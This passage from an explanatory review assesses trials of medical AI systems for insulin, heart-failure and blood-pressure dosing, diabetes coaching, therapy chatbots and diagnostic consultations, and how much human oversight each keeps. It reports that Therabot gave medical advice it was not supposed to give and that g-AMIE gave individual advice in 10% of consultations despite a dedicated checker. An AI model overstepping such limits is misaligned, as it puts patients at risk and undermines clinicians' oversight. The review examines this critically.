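The "optimal dose" is the one at which a patient's three-day average reading first reached the goal. The difference is large for such a small trial and unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is less certain, because the software changed doses about once every eight days and the clinicians about once every five weeks. A nurse who followed the same protocol and phoned every week might have done just as well. The trial supports frequent adjustment and shows that software can deliver it without extra clinic visits, but it isn't evidence that software chooses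 doses better than a clinician who checks the readings equally often.

The adherence figures are less reliable than they look because the researchers couldn't tell missed injections from unlogged ones in the usual-care group. Blood sugar in that group also got worse during the trial, which may exaggerate the software's benefit.

The three patients in the software group who did not reach the goal seem to have used the software much less. On average, the whole group logged data on 50 of the 56 days, and the 13 successful patients on 54. This implies that the other three averaged about 33 days, and they had about three dose changes each rather than eight. Software like this doesn't help much if patients stop using it, and eight weeks is a short time to measure how many would stop.

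No one had an adverse event that needed a clinician to step in, and the software reduced the dose after all 11 mild episodes in its group. But having no severe episodes among 16 people is compatible with a true risk of up to about 17% over eight weeks, so the trial provides very little evidence about rare, serious harm. It also relied on people reporting their own readings correctly. The researchers enrolled 32 of the 330 people they screened and excluded anyone who couldn't manage the technology at home.

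### UpDoc and the move to language models

Sharif Vakili, one of the trial's authors, is now promoting UpDoc, a commercial product whose developer also takes part in the US government's heart-failure programme. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the FDA cleared the insulin software in December 2025 and the company announced the clearance in June 2026. By then the company had $18 million in seed funding and was starting its first deployments at major health systems, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026).

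The FDA's summary describes a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes. People with type 1 diabetes should not use it. Much as in the trial, a healthcare provider sets each patient's treatment plan, including how the insulin dose should change, and the software computes doses from those settings. The provider can then monitor the patient's readings, adherence and progress.

UpDoc differs mainly in using a large language model to talk to patients, and the company describes it as the first medical software of this kind to get clearance. A separate part of the software makes the clinical decisions, including the choice of dose. Digital Health Insights reports that this separation seems to have made the product easier to validate.

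This is a sensible design, because a developer can exhaustively test fixed dosing rules but not everything a language model might produce. But if the model records a blood sugar of 210 as 110, the rules will still calculate the wrong dose. A test of the whole product would therefore need to include people who mumble, change their minds mid-sentence or give yesterday's reading by mistake.

UpDoc got its clearance through the 510(k) route, which generally requires a developer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Clearance therefore doesn't imply that a larger trial has confirmed the Stanford result. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 for *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, and seem to have found no larger trial of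 conversational insulin software.

### When the comparison is a specialist

That review covers seven randomised trials published between 2020 and 2025, five of them in people with type 1 diabetes. The trial by Ying and colleagues is the most useful for judging the Stanford result, because the comparison group got close attention too. It enrolled adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes who were staying in Chinese hospitals. For five days, either a machine-learning system recommended their insulin doses or senior endocrinologists set them.

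Blood sugar was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, which met the trial's non-inferiority criterion. Low blood sugar and serious adverse events did not increase. The software therefore did about as well as specialists who were adjusting doses over the same few days, which fits the idea that much of the Stanford gain came from adjusting doses more often.

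The Chinese system was decision support. Doctors could reject any recommendation, but they adopted 98.9% of them, so the trial comes close to testing the software alone. It doesn't settle whether the doctors could have been left out, because the one recommendation in about 90 that they rejected may have been a dangerous dose or an unimportant difference of opinion, and average blood sugar wouldn't show which.

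AIDANET, another system in the review, is far more autonomous. It is an artificial pancreas for type 1 diabetes, in which a sensor measures blood sugar and a pump delivers small doses of insulin throughout the day, too many for anyone to approve one by one. The version in the trial used a small neural network that imitates an earlier dosing algorithm. In a retrospective check, 99% of its doses were within about 0.03 units of the earlier algorithm's, and there were no deviations when blood sugar was already low.

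Six adults used AIDANET for a week while researchers monitored their safety remotely. Their average blood sugar was 161 mg/dL, compared with 168 during a week on their usual commercial systems. This is promising, but the study was a feasibility test and too small for a formal comparison.

The review also includes a null result for ABC4D, an adaptive calculator that suggests insulin doses. Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted insulin management appears safe and gives results comparable to conventional care, which is a fair description of the seven trials together. They didn't pool the results because the trials are so different. A fixed set of rules for one injection a day works very differently from a neural network that controls a pump, so good results for one are weak evidence about the other.

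### Heart failure: a language model recommends the drugs

Adjusting insulin involves one drug and mostly one number. Adjusting drugs for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, in which the heart pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat, is more complicated. Patients should usually take drugs from four classes. Doctors start most of these at low doses and raise them over several weeks, while watching blood pressure, heart rate, potassium and kidney function. Each adjustment requires deciding which drug to change as well as by how much.

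Delays are also common in heart failure treatment. In England, only 46% of patients in hospital with heart failure promptly received all four types of drug in 2024, according to figures in *Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization* (Navarese, Leader and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes ASSIST-HF, a pilot trial at the Lister Hospital, north of London. It randomised 60 newly diagnosed patients, 30 to care guided by an AI assistant and 30 to usual care from doctors or specialist nurses.

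Every two weeks, a researcher with no medical or nursing qualifications saw or phoned each patient in the AI group. The researcher read questions from a script and typed the answers into a website, along with the patient's blood pressure, heart rate, weight and recent blood test results. The software searched a library of heart-failure guidelines for relevant passages and added them to the prompt for GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 then produced a recommendation, with reasons, for each type of drug.

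Unlike the Stanford software, this assistant used a language model to work out the treatment. The developers tried to contain the risks with fixed limits. For example, the assistant was not supposed to start or increase certain drugs if the patient's blood pressure, heart rate or kidney function was below a threshold, or if potassium was too high. If the patient had warning signs such as fainting, chest pain or breathlessness at rest, it was supposed to recommend escalation and hold off on dose increases.

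Before the trial, the team ran hundreds of anonymised real cases through the assistant, and a cardiologist reviewed each recommendation. When a disagreement came from a fault in the assistant, the team revised its prompts or safety thresholds, and they repeated this process until the cardiologists in charge were satisfied. Navarese and colleagues don't give an error rate from this stage. One would have been useful, especially for cases the team hadn't used to improve the prompts.

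During the trial, a consultant cardiologist reviewed every recommendation before it took effect. The cardiologist could accept, change or reject it, and wrote any prescription. So although people without medical training ran the visits, the assistant was decision support, at Level 2 on PHTI's scale. The cardiologist had no contact with the patient, so the review was fairly light and depended on what the researcher had typed in.

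After 12 weeks, patients in the AI group were closer to the recommended treatment for every class of drug. They had lower levels of NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain, and fewer hospital admissions for heart failure. They also rated the approach highly.

These results have the same problem as Stanford's. The AI group had a visit every two weeks, with blood tests as needed, while patients in usual care had appointments when the service could provide them. Navarese and colleagues list the fixed schedule of visits first when explaining how the system might work. A third group with the same visits and the same cardiologist but no AI would have shown how much the assistant contributed. Without that group, the pilot is decent evidence for frequent, organised follow-up by staff who are easier to recruit than cardiologists, but much weaker evidence for GPT-4.

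The trial was also not blinded, and with only 30 people in each group, one or two admissions can change the results considerably. Its researchers call all the findings hypothesis-generating.

The assistant and the cardiologist had no disagreements over safety, across about 180 recommendations if all 30 patients had six visits. An assistant that made one dangerous recommendation in every 100 would still have about a 16% chance of making none in 180. The cardiologist also saw the assistant's recommendation before giving an opinion, and agreeing with a reasonable-looking plan is easier than coming up with the same plan independently. A stricter test would have the cardiologist write down a plan before seeing the assistant's.

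The safety reporting could also have missed some harms. The protocol sorted adverse events into inappropriate recommendations and technical faults, so it isn't clear how it would classify a patient fainting after a dose increase that everyone considered appropriate. The trial excluded people with advanced kidney disease or dementia, who are among the hardest to treat by a protocol.

The trial's planned outcomes didn't include how long the cardiologist spent on each review, either. One cardiologist could supervise many patients if each review takes a minute, but if it takes ten, the hospital saves much less and the pressure to drop the review will be greater.

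### daGOAT: choosing transplant patients for ruxolitinib

Everyone in the insulin and heart-failure trials needed the drugs, and only the dose had to be decided. daGOAT, a model from the Institute of Hematology & Blood Diseases Hospital in Tianjin, China, is used to help decide who gets a drug at all.

The patients have received blood-forming stem cells from a donor, often to treat leukaemia. The donor's immune cells can attack the patient's body, a complication called graft-versus-host disease, which can be fatal when severe. Ruxolitinib, a drug that dampens the immune response, might prevent it. But the drug can also lower blood counts, which is a reason not to give it to patients who would be fine without it. daGOAT is meant to predict which patients are in danger.

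The registry entry in BiotechHunter's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients* lists a study of 115 patients that ran from January 2023 to December 2024. Patients the model classed as high-risk were to take 5 mg of ruxolitinib twice a day, and those at moderate risk 2.5 mg twice a day. Treatment lasted until at least day 60 after the transplant and ended after day 100.

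The dose for each risk level was set in advance, so nobody needed to choose one once the model had classified a patient. Treatment could still change afterwards. For example, if a patient's white blood cell count fell dangerously low, the plan allowed halving the dose or pausing treatment "as appropriate", which presumably leaves the decision to the treating doctors. Patients could restart when their blood counts had recovered.

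The study had no randomised control group. According to the Institute of Hematology & Blood Diseases Hospital's *A prospective, single-arm clinical trial of prevention of severe acute graft-versus-host disease* (2024), the plan was to compare each participant with three earlier patients, matched by propensity score. A propensity score estimates how likely a patient was to be in one group rather than the other, based on recorded characteristics such as age and diagnosis. Comparing patients with similar scores makes the groups alike on those characteristics.

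It can't make them alike on anything the hospital didn't record. Doctors may have been less likely to suggest a study to frail patients, for example, and frailty is often hard to find in a medical record. The groups also come from different periods, and transplant care can improve from one year to the next.

The protocol gives an earlier rate of severe disease of 18%, which would mean about 21 cases among 115 patients. If better donor selection and nursing had already lowered the rate to 12%, about 14 patients would develop severe disease even with no effect from ruxolitinib. The model would then appear to have prevented a third of the expected cases. Matching patients on age and diagnosis wouldn't correct this.

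Timing can also bias the comparison. Under the follow-up trial's plan, the model makes its predictions between days 17 and 23 after the transplant, so anyone who then gets the drug has already survived the first couple of weeks, often without severe disease. If the matched patients include people who fell ill in those weeks, the comparison favours the model. Researchers can avoid this by including only earlier patients who were still well on the same day after transplant.

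A randomised trial should deal with most of these problems. Syfrah (2026), a site that republishes trial registry entries, lists a phase 3 trial with a target of 438 patients with half-matched donors. It was due to begin in June 2026, and the main results should be complete at the end of 2027. The secondary outcomes, which include survival and relapse, will matter about as much as the main one, because the donor cells that attack the patient's body can also attack any remaining leukaemia. A drug that holds those cells back could protect the body but make a relapse more likely.

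However, the control group will get standard preventive treatment without ruxolitinib, so the trial tests the model and the drug together. If ruxolitinib works in most transplant patients, even a model that assigned risk levels at random would lead to better outcomes than in the control group, because some of its patients would get a useful drug. To test whether the predictions help, researchers would need another group in which everyone takes ruxolitinib, or in which doctors choose who takes it.

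Syfrah's entry has the same provision for halving or stopping the drug when blood counts fall. It doesn't specify whether a doctor must approve the model's classification before treatment starts. If doctors can quietly decline to treat a patient whom the model has classed as high-risk, a good result would be partly due to their judgment, and the trial would show less about how well the model works on its own.

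### Blood pressure at NYU Langone

High blood pressure would be a much bigger market for this kind of software than any of the conditions above. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, has built an AI assistant for its home blood pressure monitoring programme. A human is still involved in every change of dose. Devin Mann, who directs digital health innovation there, expects that involvement to end within five years, according to MedCity News' *NYU Langone Health*. Paul Testa, the group's chief health informatics officer, agrees and sees "no reason" to keep a human in that role.

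Testa argues that bringing a patient's blood pressure to target often takes six to nine months, mainly because each small adjustment requires another contact with the health system. These adjustments follow established guidelines and depend on objective readings from home. Mann adds that there aren't enough staff to provide all the care that guidelines recommend. He thinks clinicians should spend their time on unusual cases and on conversations that need trust and persuasion.

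This is a forecast from two people who run such a programme, and no trial yet supports it. Skalidis, Maurizi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Digital Health for Hypertension*, reviewed research published up to the end of 2024 and found that no randomised trial had validated an AI system for adjusting blood pressure drugs. The closest candidate was CURATE.AI, which estimates how a patient responds to a drug from a few of that patient's readings at different doses. Full results from its pilot had not yet been reported. Software that coaches people with high blood pressure on diet and exercise has been tested more, but it does not adjust their drugs.

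Older evidence without AI gives Mann and Testa some support. In the TASMIN-SR trial, patients who measured their blood pressure at home and adjusted their own drugs under a set plan had lower systolic pressure than patients in usual care. In a trial of software that advised doctors on prescribing, with 2,111 patients, adherence to guidelines was slightly better with the software (7% against 5%), but blood pressure was no different after 18 months. The trials had different populations and programmes, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the Stanford results, where patients did better when dose changes no longer had to wait for an appointment.

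I would expect the hard part to be the information that a blood pressure cuff doesn't provide.

Lisinopril, for example, also requires blood tests, because potassium can rise while home blood pressure readings look excellent. A patient on insulin can take the most important reading at home before breakfast, but a patient on lisinopril has to go to a laboratory for the potassium test. Software that adjusts blood pressure drugs without a human would need a firm rule for patients who never get tested, and staff to follow up when the rule blocks a dose increase. Skalidis and colleagues would keep clinicians to handle such exceptions and safety checks. NYU's current arrangement already does this, because a person can refuse a dose change before the patient takes the pill.

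## Lifestyle coaching and talk therapy

Developers removed the human from treatments that consist mostly of advice and conversation before they tried to do so with drugs. The trials of these treatments are also larger than most trials on drug doses. The two best known are a year-long trial of automated coaching for people at risk of diabetes and a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot.

### An AI programme to prevent diabetes

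Nearly 98 million American adults have prediabetes, blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for type 2 diabetes, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025). The standard treatment is the Diabetes Prevention Program, a year-long course on diet and exercise. In the original study, people who completed it were 58% less likely to develop diabetes.

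The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, recognises diabetes prevention programmes that meet its standards. A trained lifestyle coach has to give at least 16 sessions in the first six months and six more in the second, following an approved curriculum. Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues (2024) report in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* that there is only one recognised programme for every 45,000 adults with prediabetes, and that only about 35% of people referred take part.

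Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, tested whether an app could do a human coach's job. They randomly assigned 368 adults with prediabetes who were overweight or obese to an app called Sweetch or to a human-led programme, which met by video because of the pandemic. After participants were referred, the researchers did nothing to encourage them to take part.

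Sweetch coaches users mainly through push notifications, not a chatbot, and comes with a bathroom scale that connects to their phone. Abusamaan and colleagues describe how the app chooses its notifications. It automatically collects data such as steps, sleep, location and calendar entries, and users can add their meals. From this data it predicts what is getting in the user's way. If the calendar is full, for example, it treats the problem as a lack of opportunity and picks a message to suit. It then checks whether the user acted on the message, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from rewards and penalties, uses the result to choose later messages. Users can turn the notifications off, but they can't change how often they come.

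The main outcome was the CDC's benchmark for reducing diabetes risk. Participants met it if their HbA1c stayed below 6.5% and they did at least one of the following by the end of the year: lost 5% of their weight, lost 4% and exercised for at least 150 minutes a week, or lowered their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points. The 2026 review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* gives the results for each part.

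| | AI app | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Met the benchmark | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and exercised 150 minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points (130 people per group) | 26.9% | 26.9% |

The share of people who reached the benchmark was 0.2 percentage points lower in the app group, and the confidence interval allowed for a true difference of up to 8.2 points. That was within the non-inferiority margin of 15 points, so the app passed. The margin was generous, because in a large enough trial an app that got only about 18% of people to the benchmark could also have passed, though this app did much better than that.

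How much either programme achieved is less clear, because the trial had no group without one. A drop of 0.2 points in HbA1c is small, and people who got only usual care in Alive-PD, an earlier trial of automated coaching described in *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*, had an average drop of 0.18 points in six months.

Patient Care Online reports that 74% of the people who met the benchmark in the app group had completed the programme, compared with 56% in the human-led group. This implies that, across both groups, about 36% of completers and 26% of everyone else met the benchmark. Some people probably learned something before dropping out, and completers may have been more motivated to begin with. Still, the trial is better evidence that the two programmes work about equally well than that either is very effective.

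The app's clearest advantage was that more people started it. The gap might be larger in ordinary practice, because the researchers made the human-led courses unusually easy to join by paying for them and pausing enrolment when no course was due to start within 30 days. The completion rates are harder to compare because completing a human-led course meant attending at least eight sessions in the first six months, while app users only had to use the app in at least eight different weeks. Both groups also had to stay involved for at least nine months.

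Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, looked at how 151 people in the app group had used the app. The median user opened it on 98 days out of about 330, and use declined over the year. Half of those who answered a survey agreed that the scale had helped them, but only 29% said the same of the notifications, the part that relied most on AI. Perhaps people mainly benefited from weighing themselves and seeing the results on a graph. A trial could test this by giving the comparison group the same tracking tools without the AI coaching.

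### A coaching app for blood pressure

An earlier trial tested AI coaching for high blood pressure. In *Effect of Home Blood Pressure Monitoring via a Smartphone Hypertension Coaching Application*, Persell, Peprah and colleagues (2020) gave home monitors to 333 adults whose blood pressure was not under control and randomised them to one of two apps. One app used AI to coach them on measuring their blood pressure and on healthy habits, while the other only tracked their readings.

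Over six months, average systolic pressure fell from 140.6 to 132.3 mmHg in the coaching group and from 141.8 to 135 mmHg in the tracking group, according to Healio's *Coaching app similar to tracking app for hypertension control* (2020). After adjustment, the coaching group's pressure was 2.0 mmHg lower than the tracking group's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 4.9 mmHg lower to 0.8 mmHg higher (p = 0.16), according to Parlakyıldız and Koçak's *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* (2026).

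The coaching may have helped a little, but most of the improvement happened without it. Regular measurement could explain some of the drop in both groups, and so could chance, because people who join a trial when their readings are high tend to have lower ones later. The result is little guide to how well software can adjust drugs, because this app only gave advice. The Stanford insulin software could affect its target measure much more directly.

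Older coaching software also handled unscripted conversation poorly, which is a serious limitation in coaching and a worse one in therapy. Parlakyıldız and Koçak describe a pilot of Paola, an exercise and diet assistant that responded appropriately 96% of the time during scripted check-ins but correctly handled only 21% of spontaneous exchanges.

### Therabot

Early therapy chatbots delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Woebot was the first to go through a randomised trial, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. After two weeks, students who used it had a moderately larger drop in depression than students who only got information, but the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety.

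Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, generates its own replies, so users can talk to it about anything. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

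Chatbot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and their concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. The improvements were significantly larger than those on the waiting list, but a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because the people on it know they are getting no treatment. The researchers describe the results as comparable to outpatient therapy, but nobody in the trial was assigned to a therapist.

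Therabot sent its replies without a clinician's approval, so it was autonomous, but staff checked the conversations. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

Users sent about 26,000 messages in all, so staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000, or about one for every eight users. At the same rates, a service with 100,000 users would need around 28,000 interventions and corrections over a similar period. These figures include only the problems that staff noticed.

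Michael Heinz, the Therabot trial's first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". In July 2026, Therabot was still in beta testing, and several more trials were finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

### Harder comparisons

The largest trial of 2026, Shoshani's *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, compared a chatbot called Kai with human-led group therapy and a waiting list in 995 distressed university students in Israel. The average score on a standard anxiety questionnaire fell from 7.27 to 6.28 with Kai, according to Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants*. The final score was 2.17 points better than with group therapy and 2.15 points better than on the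 waiting list. Differences in depression were not significant after adjustment for other factors.

More than half of Kai's advantage in anxiety arose because the other two groups got worse. Group therapy, in sessions of about 20 students, did no better against anxiety than the waiting list, so Kai outperformed a treatment that wasn't working. Shoshani is Kai's chief psychologist, according to ConsultantLive (2026). According to a press release on EurekAlert!, Kai alerts a human support team, on call day and night, when it detects acute distress.

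Two smaller trials found no clear benefit. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone, and report no significant differences in depression or anxiety. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports that patients waiting for NHS therapy in London improved by almost exactly the same amount with or without the chatbot Wysa. But that trial randomised only 76 people and lost touch with 30 of them, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

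AI may do better at narrower tasks. In a Swedish study of online CBT for social anxiety, participants improved almost as much with feedback from AI as with feedback from a human therapist, although they had expected more from the human (Stockholm University, *AI or human?*, 2026).

*Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a press release from the therapy software company Limbic, describes a study in which clinicians rated session transcripts without knowing who had conducted the sessions. About 74% of the sessions with Limbic's AI scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions. This is strong evidence that AI can apply CBT techniques well, but high transcript ratings don't guarantee that patients will get better.

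Average symptoms can also improve when many people don't benefit. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 users of a chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. Average symptoms fell substantially within ten weeks, but the researchers classed 57% of users as not responding. The study had no control group.

### What the FDA has allowed

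The FDA had not authorised any generative AI product for a mental health condition by late September 2026, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from an app company. The agency has cleared some prescription apps that don't hold conversations, such as one for schizophrenia in July 2026.

An FDA advisory committee discussed therapy chatbots in November 2025. The agency's concerns included software that fails to detect suicidal thoughts and users who form unhealthy attachments to it, according to National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026). Moen found no public follow-up from the FDA. Many apps the FDA has never authorised are on sale with claims of clinical benefit. The White House wants lighter regulation and has asked Congress to override state AI laws.

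In August 2026 the FDA admitted one AI therapy service, Unpacked, to TEMPO, a pilot that lets companies offer new technology while they collect data for the agency. Unpacked's AI voice agent conducts CBT sessions by telephone with older Americans and others on Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme. Limbic, which runs the service, says clinicians review the sessions, get real-time safety alerts and can take over. Nobody approves what the agent says before the patient hears it, but a clinician remains responsible for every patient.

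### Why coaching came before prescribing

Coaching was easier to delegate partly because it was never reserved for doctors. Trained coaches run diabetes prevention courses, and exercise doesn't require a prescription. An app that replaces a coach therefore doesn't need the kind of legal waiver that Utah has given for prescribing. The CDC already recognised online programmes before this trial, though most still used human coaches.

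Mistakes also do less harm than with drugs. If Sweetch suggests a walk at a bad moment, the user ignores it, and the algorithm can learn from that. For many patients, the alternative to software is no help at all. Dartmouth's researchers estimate there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

The argument that mistakes do little harm is much weaker for therapy, because a bad reply to a suicidal person could contribute to a death. The main trials kept humans in charge of this danger. Shoshani's trial excluded students with suicidal thoughts, and Therabot's staff stepped in when users expressed them. The results support letting software handle much of the ordinary conversation, but they don't show that it could manage a crisis alone.

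These trials are even less informative about drugs. The diabetes trial excluded people with unstable heart disease and anyone already taking drugs to lower blood sugar, and its researchers expected no serious harm that would require stopping the programme. Its main outcome also reflects a year of messages, so a few bad ones would hardly affect it, whereas a single wrong dose can put a patient in hospital. Some of the findings carry over. App use fell over the year, which would matter for any software that relies on patients to report their readings. Therabot sometimes gave medical advice it wasn't supposed to give, which would be worrying if similar software renewed psychiatric drugs, as in one of Utah's pilots.

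A margin that allows 15 fewer people in every 100 to reach a weight or blood sugar goal may be tolerable if the app serves many more patients, but the same margin would be unacceptable for serious injuries.

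## Whole consultations by a chatbot

The software in the earlier trials dealt with a type of problem that was known in advance. In primary care, a patient with a cough might have a cold, asthma or heart failure, so a system that runs the whole consultation has to ask the right questions and reach a diagnosis before it can propose a treatment. Several systems now do all of this, but far fewer have permission to act on the result.

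### Diagnosis from written cases

AI is much better than generalist doctors at diagnosing difficult cases on paper. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents discuss a case, ask questions and order tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians scored 46.8%.

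Most of this ability comes from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the complex cases right by itself, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard, but the study included neither.

MAI-DxO was tested on written simulations rather than patients. When a case file didn't contain the answer to a question, the software playing the patient's side could generate one, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. The emergency cases came from people who were admitted to hospital and had a final diagnosis, so they can't show how often the AI would order needless tests for the many people who see a family doctor with nothing serious. The study also didn't test whether the AI's treatments would be safe. Microsoft now plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center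 in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system alongside their normal care.

### Drafting a plan for a doctor to approve

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical conversations. Google has mostly tested it with actors playing patients, including in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a study of guideline-based care over several visits. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025) introduced guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, which takes the patient's history but leaves the advice to a doctor.

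One part of g-AMIE asks about the patient's symptoms, lists possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow the list. Another part checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any individual medical advice (a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that patient). After the chat, g-AMIE writes a case note with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message telling the patient about them. A doctor reads and edits these, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

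The test used 60 scenarios, half of them involving conditions that British guidance doesn't expect physician assistants to handle independently. Actors went through each scenario by text chat once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to withhold advice and write the same documents as g-AMIE. More experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the consultation, and independent physicians rated the results.

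| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Put the correct diagnosis first (scored by AI) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

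Each scenario also had ten warning signs that examiners thought a clinician should ask about. g-AMIE covered 64% of them, more than either group of clinicians (40% and 52%).

The comparison put the clinicians at a disadvantage, because they don't normally consult by text or refuse to tell patients what they think is wrong. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates their performance. g-AMIE gave advice in 10% of consultations, even though it had a separate checker solely to prevent this.

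The reviewing doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. Raters approved of the reviewing doctor's decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. They usually disapproved because they thought the doctor hadn't edited the notes properly. Still, reviewers often added escalations, which may help a patient who needs a hospital more than a better list of diagnoses would. In one example, g-AMIE's note didn't mention that the patient might need inpatient care.

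Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text, though the consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study. Talking is usually faster than typing, so the time saved over an ordinary appointment may well be smaller.

A clinic in Saudi Arabia has tried a similar division of labour with real patients. Synyi AI, a Shanghai company, opened it with a local hospital group in the eastern region of Al Ahsa in April 2025. Ata's *Inside Saudi Arabia’s AI doctor clinic* describes a virtual doctor, "Dr. Hua", that can diagnose and prescribe independently. Patients describe their symptoms on a tablet, and staff help with tests such as X-rays.

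A human doctor reviews and signs each of Dr. Hua's treatment plans without seeing the patient, and other doctors are on standby for emergencies, according to EnterpriseAM. This review makes Dr. Hua a decision-support tool. The Decoder's *A Tencent-backed startup has brought an AI doctor to the clinic* reports that it covered about 30 respiratory conditions at first and that the company hoped the pilot would produce the data it needed for regulatory approval.

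Destination KSA's *Robo-doc* reports an error rate below 0.3% in testing before the clinic opened, but doesn't define an error. The share of plans that doctors changed before signing would be more useful, but the available reports, which date from around the launch, don't include it or any results for patients.

### AMIE with real patients

Between April and November 2025, patients of a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess talked to AMIE. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, as Schaekermann (2026), one of the study's leaders, announced on Google's blog in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

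The patients had booked an urgent appointment about a single problem, and chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and told them the possible diagnoses. If they asked, it also suggested next steps to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary, and ran the appointment as usual. AMIE also wrote a treatment plan, but the researchers kept it from patient and doctor and used it only for evaluation.

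A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and had to stop it if someone was in danger, if the patient became very distressed or asked to stop, or if AMIE seemed likely to cause harm. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. Clinics could not supervise nearly this closely in routine use, because a doctor has to watch the whole chat and the patient still needs an appointment.

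No supervisor stopped any of the 100 completed chats. Brodeur and colleagues list three supervisor comments: one to rule out a possible emergency, one to explain when to seek emergency care, and one because AMIE had described a past operation as still to come. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the *Lancet* version, reports one hallucination and five cases that needed clinical clarification.

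With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also at fairly low risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The study therefore couldn't test whether AMIE recognises a real patient who needs to go to hospital at once, which may be the most important thing for an unsupervised system to get right.

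Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. Two of the 100 patients had missed their appointment, which left 98 for the analysis.

| Where the final diagnosis appeared on AMIE's list | Patients (of 98) |
|---|---|
| First | 55 (56%) |
| In the top three | 73 (75%) |
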